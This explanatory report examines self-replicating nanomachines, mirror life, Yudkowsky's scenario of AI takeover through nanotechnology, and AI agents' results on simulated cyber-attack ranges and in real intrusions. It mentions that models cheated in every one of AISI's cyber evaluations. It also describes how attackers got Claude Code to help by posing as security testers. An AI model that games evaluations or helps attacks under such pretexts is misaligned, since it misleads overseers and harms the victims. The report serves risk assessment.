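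Jones raised several other problems. The surface of a small piece of diamond can rearrange itself into something like graphite, which might ruin a gear. Simulations of diamond surfaces rubbing together showed much more friction than Drexler had estimated, and this would heat the machine. Drexler had described the motor only in outline. The machine would need a near-perfect vacuum inside, but it would have to take in raw materials without letting in water or oxygen. Jones wrote that, as a reviewer, he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop this technology and suggest spending $2 million on preliminary studies.

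Working in a vacuum would be much harder for grey goo than for a factory, because a replicator loose in a forest would have to extract the few molecules it could use from wet wood, sap and soil. Drexler also considers his analysis of small, mobile assemblers less certain than his later work on factories, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. So even a working nanofactory would not prove that anyone could build grey goo.

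When Jones repeated his criticisms in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called several of them "research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that gears would sit inside sealed housings, that most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure if chemists treat the surface properly, and that experiments had found extremely low friction between some surfaces. They added that there had been no intense research on such machines. The lack of results therefore doesn't prove that the designs fail, but it also means that nobody had tested them. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* quotes a later interview in which Jones said that there had been some progress on surfaces, shaking and friction until about 2008, but that he knew of none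 on the motor or the vacuum.

Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* noted that the magazine's contents page said the robots in Jones's article "violate the laws of physics". But Jones had written in 2004 that he did not think Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law, only that it was the approach "least likely to deliver results".

### The National Academies' assessment

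Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Academies produced something close to one. A law of 3 December 2003 ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form structures without anyone placing them. The committee also chose to examine Drexler's proposals. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reported that his arguments used accepted science but that experimenters had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of the systems he proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

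The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

Errors add up as a structure grows. To have a 50% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a machine could fail only about once in every 1.4 million steps. Living cells get by with higher error rates because they find and repair many of their mistakes. An assembler could do the same, but it would need extra parts for checking and repair. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments.

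### Forty years of moving atoms

Experiments since then have mostly used scanning probe microscopes, which move an extremely sharp tip over a surface and can push, pull or pick up single atoms with it. Drexler's machines would depend on mechanosynthesis, the making of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning atoms or molecules, which is harder than what many of the best-known experiments did.

| Year | What researchers did | Temperature | Speed |
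|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | IBM slid 35 xenon atoms across nickel to spell its name | 4 K (−269°C) | About 22 hours |
| 2000 | A team in Berlin joined two small molecules on copper | 20 K (−253°C) | One reaction at a time |
| 2003 | A team in Osaka pulled single atoms out of a silicon surface and filled a gap with another | About 78 K (−195°C) | One atom at a time |
| 2008 | The Osaka team and colleagues swapped silicon and tin atoms to write "Si" | Room temperature | About 1.5 hours |
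| 2026 | CBN Nano Technologies placed 18 carbon atoms on silicon | 4 K | Not published |

The xenon atoms were held so weakly that they would have drifted away if the metal had warmed up. The Berlin team made a true chemical bond, which Jones thought Smalley's argument would have ruled out, but they drove the reaction with electrons from the microscope's tip, so it was not purely mechanical. The Osaka experiments used force alone on strongly bonded atoms, and the one in 2008 worked at room temperature. In that experiment, the tip swapped one kind of atom for the other, which produced a flat pattern within the surface.

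Diamond, the material Drexler most wanted to use, has been much harder to work with. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised Freitas and Merkle's plans and then agreed to test some of them. His team started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its atomic sharpness on the hard diamond, and each time the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal to resharpen it. The team then switched to silicon. At 5 K, it used force to flip pairs of atoms from one tilt to the other, which made a tiny mechanical switch but added no atoms to the surface.

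In 2023, Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

### Carbon on silicon in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa, has since made a small start on one. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2017, according to a biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers from CBN Nano Technologies.

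The company reverses the usual scanning probe microscope, which has one sharp tip above a flat surface. Its version has a flat silicon chip above a surface covered with many upright molecules, each carrying two carbon atoms at its top. When the chip presses down on a molecule, the carbon bonds to the chip while still bonded to the molecule. As the chip pulls away, one of the bonds has to break, so the experiment directly tests Smalley's sticky fingers problem.

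The results depended on the molecule's design. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the carbon stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). Often the molecule instead kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The researchers then changed the molecule so that it held the carbon more tightly. The new version kept its carbon and pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 K. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape.

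In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) changed the surface instead, covering the silicon with hydrogen except where they wanted carbon to go. The carbon formed the intended structure in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Smalley was right that molecular fingers stick, but at least in these cases, chemists can evidently choose which bond will break.

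Cowie and colleagues also added more carbon to the pairs they had already placed, producing four-carbon chains that nobody had reported before. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs. For a pattern of two four-carbon chains side by side, the four steps had success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the whole pattern.

This is good evidence for mechanosynthesis, with some qualifications. The researchers worked out what they had built by comparing microscope images with simulations. They used voltage to prepare the molecules and the surface, although transferring the carbon needed only force. The company hopes to sell products based on the method and has not released the data behind the work by Blue and colleagues.

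### How far is this from a machine that builds a machine?

These experiments are very far from a replicator. CBN's patterns have no moving parts. The equipment needs extreme cold and a near-perfect vacuum, and human chemists make the molecules that carry the carbon. Each molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and then the researchers use a new one. A replicator would have to make these molecules itself or reload the used ones.

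Errors are also far too common. Cowie and colleagues counted attempts at four kinds of step, and 24 of 351 failed, or about one in 15. The failure rate would have to be almost 100,000 times lower to give a 50% chance of completing a million steps without repairs. Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom that one step had left behind, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

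CBN has not published its speed. At ten atoms an hour, roughly the pace of the 2008 experiment, placing the three million atoms for one arm would take about 34 years. Drexler assumed a million atoms a second, which is 360 million times as fast. Automation and many tools working in parallel could narrow that gap, but nobody has shown by how much.

Smalley's prediction that very few reactions would be reliable also still holds. CBN can put carbon on silicon, add carbon to carbon, and remove silicon. In 2025 it showed that it can also remove hydrogen. The list will probably grow, but a machine that builds a copy of itself would need enough reactions to make all of its parts, including its tools and motor.

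Bacteria copy themselves, so physics allows some kinds of replicators. Nobody knows whether it allows a dry, diamond-like one that could feed itself in a forest, because no design is complete enough to check. There isn't yet a proven route to a nanofactory either, which is an easier goal. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to develop one, says the first comprehensive description of a possible experimental route dates from 2025. It describes its own list of unsolved technical problems as "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete".

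## Could advanced AI build replicators, or use living cells instead?

Advanced AI could shorten the research needed for a self-replicating nanomachine, but nobody knows by how much, or whether such a machine can exist. AI has made its clearest progress with proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Cells are also the only replicators known to find their own food and energy outdoors, so altered or artificial life is a more realistic danger than machines made of diamond. The gravest such danger scientists have described is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Mirror life doesn't exist, but it might be possible within 10 to 30 years.

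### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop people from developing superhuman AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects such AI to kill everyone, he argued that a capable enough system would not depend on human infrastructure for long. His usual example is nanotechnology. The AI would design proteins, get people to make them, and then use them to build the first nanomachines. These nanomachines would build tougher, diamond-like ones that could copy themselves using sunlight and air.

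Yudkowsky calls this plan a lower bound, meaning that an AI would find a plan at least as good, though not necessarily this one. Bostrom defended his takeover story in the same way. But a plan sets a lower bound only if it would work. If dry nanomachines turn out to be impossible, or to need fifty years of experiments, this plan doesn't establish the least a superhuman AI could do.

Living things provide a firmer lower bound on what is possible, and Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now start from them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are already solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions. In other organisms, proteins make harder materials, such as bone and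 wood.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better than this, because evolution has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, and each is present in 10% of a population. The chance that an organism has all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination. A designer could put in all five at once. A molecular arm would be useless until it was complete, so the fact that no organism has evolved one is little evidence that it can't work.

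They also note that Drexler's arm would have needed millions of atoms, while a similar machine, later sketched atom by atom, would need only 2,596. At ten atoms an hour, placing that many would take about 11 days instead of decades, but nobody has built the machine.

All this is a good reason to think that engineers could improve on biology. It doesn't show that the possible improvements include a dry, diamond-like machine that feeds itself, or how long it would take to find one. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out such technology, though they say their book's case doesn't depend on this. Yudkowsky's earlier guesses were far too optimistic. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology by 2010.

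### Why critics expect slow progress

In *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger bhauth questioned whether machines could outdo cells. The post argued that a machine that melted its materials, as most 3D printers do, couldn't keep one spot hot because heat spreads too easily at such a small scale. A machine made mostly of metal would soon run short of it, since a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, which need only traces. bhauth also thought that living things could already do nearly everything useful with carbon chemistry at ordinary temperatures.

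The first two objections rule out particular designs, and a machine that melts nothing and contains little metal avoids both. The third applies to far more designs, but Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair answer to it, which is that evolution cannot easily reach a design that needs many changes at once. People build silicon transistors, for example, though no cell has evolved one.

Time is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. An AI might try to avoid slow laboratory work by simulating the chemistry, but computers can solve the known equations exactly only for very small systems. The computing needed for one standard high-accuracy method grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so simulating twice as many atoms takes 128 times as much computing, and simulating ten times as many takes ten million times as much.

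Chemists mostly use rougher methods, which can give different results. Freitas, Merkle and colleagues simulated a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond and found that the better of two versions failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it worked every time. Only an experiment could settle which result was right, and when Moriarty's team tried to work on diamond, it couldn't even get a clear image of the surface. Moriarty said in 2023 that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off.

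Experiments also take time, however fast an AI thinks. Someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. An AI can learn the board game Go by playing a huge number of games against itself, but Yudkowsky agrees that it couldn't learn nanotechnology through a million failed attempts. He concludes that an AI able to build it would have to succeed at something very different from what it had practised. For the same reason, his critics expect many failures first.

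Yudkowsky and Soares reply in a second supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, and compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

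But they think an intelligent enough AI could also shorten the time spent on physical tests. It could learn more from old data, find a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is right. For example, they cite Einstein's theory of gravity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone made new observations to test it. That worked because astronomers had already measured the orbit very precisely, but nobody has comparable measurements of how diamond-like machine parts behave.

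Their other main example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years but which took 13. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, so people can speed up slow experiments. But this is a much smaller speed-up than Yudkowsky's scenario needs.

### What AI has done with molecules so far

Some older doubts about AI and chemistry have proved wrong. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking whether even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins accurately. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer in designing new proteins.

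AI now does much of that design work. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs tested worked, depending on the target. Researchers using earlier methods often had to test thousands of designs to find one that worked.

In 1981, Drexler proposed protein design as the first step towards molecular machines. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), he wrote that AI had unblocked this work after 40 years of disappointing progress, but he thought the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come. He expects design to become the bottleneck again, which would make the pace of progress depend on AI.

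That may be too hopeful, because AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly half a century. For mechanosynthesis, the success rates in CBN's 2026 papers come from fewer than a thousand attempts. An AI could learn from simulations instead. In 2025 Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their partners released more than 100 million simulation results for this kind of training. An AI trained on them can estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the method that produced the data. This weakens the objection, stronger in 2023, that simulations take too long, but the AI also learns that method's errors.

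Automated laboratories support the claim about running many experiments at once. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested about 36,000 recipes for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of making it by 40%. The task suited this approach because robots could mix the recipes in bulk and measure every result in the same way.

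Automated labs have more trouble when results are harder to interpret. In 2023 the creators of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists argued that its software had misread many measurements and that it had probably made nothing new. Mechanosynthesis poses a similar problem, because CBN's researchers have to compare microscope images with simulations to work out what they have built.

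It is difficult to predict when any of this could happen. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests choosing one precisely defined technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the technology would take to develop. For a diamond-like replicator, that estimate would be little better than a guess, because nobody can list all the steps needed to build one.

### DNA rafts, frog cells and viruses

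People have already made artificial things that copy themselves, but only with a lot of help. In 2017 a team at New York University reported doing this with tiny rafts of folded DNA. Loose rafts lined up on a set of joined rafts and joined in the same pattern. The new set then separated and served as a template too. The number of copies grew about 1.9-fold each round, reaching more than seven million after 24 rounds.

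The rafts did not make any DNA. The researchers supplied every raft ready-made, along with the temperature changes and ultraviolet light that drove each round of copying. Without these, copying would stop. Von Neumann's imaginary machine also relied on ready-made parts.

Xenobots are small clumps of about 3,000 living frog cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues reported that xenobots swimming in a dish pushed loose frog cells into piles, and that some of the piles developed into new xenobots that could do the same. Round xenobots produced at most two generations of offspring. An AI program tested shapes in simulation and proposed one like a C, which raised the maximum to four.

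The scientists took the loose cells from frog embryos and had to supply new ones for each generation. Xenobots don't eat, so a population of them could never grow beyond the cells that people gave it.

Viruses can spread without people supplying parts, though they need living cells to reproduce. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. AI can therefore already help design something that multiplies, but people still have to test the designs in a laboratory to find the few that work.

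### Mirror life

Bacteria don't need such help, but their food runs out, and viruses, predators and immune systems kill them in enormous numbers. Scientists worry about mirror life because it might escape many of these checks.

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse all these molecules together in existing life.

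In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The group included immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, as well as the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author, had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

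Their main concern is that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror-image ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out mirror bacteria invading many ecosystems and fatally infecting a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

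The bacteria would be frightening for the same reason as grey goo: they would replicate and spread by themselves, and nobody could recall them. Unlike grey goo, they wouldn't have to consume the living world to do terrible damage. According to the paper, medicines and resistant crops would probably protect only some people and places, since nobody could deploy them across the whole living world.

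These conclusions are uncertain because nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. The evidence about immunity comes from separate molecules. In experiments, for example, mirror proteins did not reliably cause animals to produce antibodies. This evidence is suggestive, but an immune system might react to some of the many other substances in a whole bacterium. Mirror bacteria might also struggle to feed, since much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for them. The researchers still think that growth outside a laboratory is plausible and that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts could do irreversible harm. They give no probability for the worst case.

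They recommend that governments forbid research aimed at creating mirror organisms, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that regulators control some of the necessary components. This is partly because the world would lose little. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make those without mirror bacteria, and they want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes. They don't trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and someone could remove any safeguards built into the bacteria.

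Some scientists found the warning about mirror bacteria premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin compared it to banning the transistor for fear that it would lead to cybercrime 30 years later. Mirror bacteria promise far smaller benefits than transistors did, which weakens the comparison.

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates 10 to 30 years. Adamala told Scientific American that she could "draw you a list of things that need to happen", and that none of them relies on a breakthrough that might never come. Nobody can write such a list for a diamond-like replicator. AI and automated laboratories are most likely to speed up work whose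 steps are already known, which is a reason to take the early end of the range seriously.

The response since 2024 has mostly been statements and recommendations. According to Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, researchers, funders and policymakers have signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells in 2025. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported in June that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, and the RAND guide describes the policy discussions as "emerging". Think Global Health warns that voluntary restraint by scientists is not enough, because once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a person determined enough to use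 it.

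## How far can AI agents carry an attack on infrastructure in tests?

The best AI agents can now take over a small, weakly defended company network in most of their test attempts if someone first gives them a way in. One model has completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant in three of ten attempts. Nobody was actively defending either network, though, and as of July 2026 no model had finished a similar test with basic security measures added.

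### What a cyber range measures

Many tests of hacking skill are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player finds a weakness in a system and uses it to retrieve hidden text. Each one tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker often has to get through many computers in turn. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attackers or defenders. Its designers put weaknesses into the machines, give the attacker a starting point and a goal, and record how many steps toward the goal the attacker completes. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI and poorly reflected how defenders monitor a network.

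A long attack is harder than any of its steps because each step adds another chance of failure, as each atom does for an assembler that has to place many of them. If a single failure ended the attempt, an agent that got each step right 95% of the time would complete a 32-step attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step it would succeed about 72% of the time, so a small gain in reliability at each step can make a long attack likely to succeed.

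Real agents can retry a failed step, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice the failure and recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported that they often did not. According to TechInformed, agents in research ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation, and failed to recover from simple errors until a person stepped in.

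### The corporate network

Most of AISI's published results come from two test ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking full control. AISI originally estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and later raised the estimate to about 20. The other range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, and the attack on it takes seven steps.

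AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model could use up to 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On the corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

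Raising the computing budget to 100 million tokens also let models complete up to 59% more steps, with no sign of levelling off, and required no extra skill from the person running the model. With that budget, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 of the 32 steps. But each tenfold increase in the budget added only about six steps. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times as much computing to average all 32.

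The step counts also make the models look further along than they were. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for all 32.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete run of the 32-step attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month, completed it in three of ten attempts. The attack was still much harder for the model than AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, where it succeeded in 73% of its attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

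| Model | AISI's result published | Corporate network completed | Industrial system completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 attempts | Never |

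Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that completes three of ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten in its first published result, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI judged Opus 5 and Mythos Preview to be about equally good at attacking small networks. AISI also found in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill.

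Even so, within months these results outdated part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. That was a fair description of the models of 2025, but Mythos Preview completed its first 32-step attack about two months after the report came out. Three successes in ten is hardly reliable, so the finding was still defensible in April. By July, when Opus 5 succeeded eight times in ten, it no longer held for small, undefended networks. The report had also noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, but test results can't overturn that statement because it concerns real attacks.

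AISI's shorter tests show similar acceleration. AISI measures the length of a task by how long an expert would take, and tracks the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the tests, which would take an expert eight to 12 hours, so the tests are now too short to measure the limit of what such models can do.

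### A model anyone can download

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is weaker than the leading American models but harder to control. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its files and run it. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it or take it back. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the files by 27 July.

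*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. K3 completed the attack on the corporate network once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so with 20 of the flaws on average.

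An attacker who succeeds only one time in ten can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The attempts would also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. On a real network, however, every failed attempt might alert the defenders, and repeated attempts by the same model would probably tend to get stuck in the same place.

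Defenders have little time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with today's best closed ones. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight model K3 came out about three months after Mythos Preview first completed the corporate network test, though K3 succeeded less often.

### The industrial plant

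Attackers often have to get through an ordinary office network before they can reach the machines that run a physical process. The Cooling Tower test includes both stages. Up to February 2026, the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got past the third. Mythos Preview also failed in April, but it got stuck in the office network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

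The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. By July, no other model AISI had tested had completed it. Opus 5 got through at most three of the five main stages, and AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about its ability to attack operational technology. The evidence that AI can carry out an attack like this by itself therefore comes from three successful runs of one model on one simulated plant. This shows that such an attack is possible in a simulation, but it is far too little evidence to estimate how often one would work elsewhere.

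Stronger models have come out since, but there are no published results for them on this range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists the disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophes that OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent, but gives no score on Cooling Tower. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company called its strongest model for cyber tasks to date, doesn't give one either.

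A study by the security company Frenos covers more models but tests only planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a goal. The models made 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while the best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American open-weight model 5.2%.

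Nobody carried out the plans, so a 90% success rate at planning does not mean that 90% of attacks would work. Frenos also sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results. Three models that its researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders cannot tell whether these three were bad at planning or refused to help.

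Frenos may also have underestimated the models, because it guided them through the tasks with fairly simple software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that when the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their ability to attack a network, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos once the firm connected it to software that supplied hacking tools and kept it on task. A low score for a model tested without such software is therefore weak evidence that an attacker couldn't do much with it.

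### What the ranges leave out

AISI's two main ranges are easier to attack than most real networks. The agent starts inside the network and is given its goal, and the designers have made sure that a path to that goal exists. The networks are also small. Suspicious activity is recorded, but nobody responds to it, so the agent doesn't need to avoid detection.

AISI's newer range, Doing Life, resembles the corporate network but has antivirus software on every machine and other standard security measures. It still has no active defenders. No model had completed it by July, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. Basic security evidently makes an attack harder but doesn't keep the best models out for long.

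An active defender can greatly limit what an AI attacker achieves. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents attacking networks that other AI agents were defending. In a simulated military intelligence network, the defending agent kept the attacker from taking over any of the 15 machines. In a simulated company, it cut the number of captured machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. These were only two networks, but the results suggest that scores from tests on undefended networks overstate what an AI attacker could do to an organisation that is watching and able to respond.

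Attackers also have to avoid detection, and AI agents have been worse at this than at breaking in. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that models left warning signals when they faced defences, and that their results varied a lot between runs. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). But a security executive told Sabin that AI agents can already scout a network without necessarily setting off alerts.

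GPT-6 Astra has improved much more at attacking than at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. The scenarios come from a benchmark that includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker, so a lack of defenders can't fully explain Astra's success. On tasks that tested how well it avoided detection, Astra scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

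Irregular also tested Astra on real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier model, but had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, reported that Astra, working without their guidance, broke through the protections of a widely used browser in its official release after 41 hours in total. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. The two companies used different targets and methods, so their findings don't strictly conflict, but it remains unclear how Astra would do against the best-protected systems.

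Other models have also succeeded without planted weaknesses. When AISI's engineers used several of them to test the institute's own live systems, the models found critical flaws that nobody had noticed. The most capable ones combined several flaws to reach data they should not have been able to see. AISI has since fixed the flaws.

Another difficulty is that industrial plants differ so much from one another. Engineers adapt their equipment over decades, so experience with one simulated plant may not carry over to a real one. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but few attackers know which command would break the machine. AI models may be starting to supply that knowledge.

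Many hazardous plants also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when the pressure or temperature leaves a safe range. An agent in a cyber range can experiment and start again after a wrong guess, but in a working plant the same mistake might trigger one of those systems or lead an engineer to investigate.

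## What have attackers already done with AI?

By December 2026, attackers had used AI agents to break into technology companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These attacks are known to have stolen data and caused some downtime for online services, but none has been reported to have cut off power or water. Hackers disrupted a small British power plant and the water supply in some American towns in the summer of 2026, but nobody has publicly shown that AI was involved in either case.

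| Case | What AI did | What people did | Known damage | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the hands-on hacking, by Anthropic's account | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | Stolen data | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Nothing publicly shown | Few details published | Changes in water pressure in some towns | Suspected Iran-linked hackers |
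| British power plant, July 2026 | Nothing publicly shown | Few details published | Four days offline | Suspected Iran-linked hackers |
| Activity against Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | Presumably everything else | None reported | Unknown |
| Swiss cases, November 2026 | Looked for weaknesses and helped to break in | Not published | Four break-ins, no major outages | Unknown |

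### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations in several countries. The first targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) confirms only a "handful" of break-ins, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

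People chose the targets and got the model to cooperate by pretending to work for security companies testing defences. Groups of AI agents then mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The agents needed a person's approval before starting a break-in, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, or taking the final selection of data.

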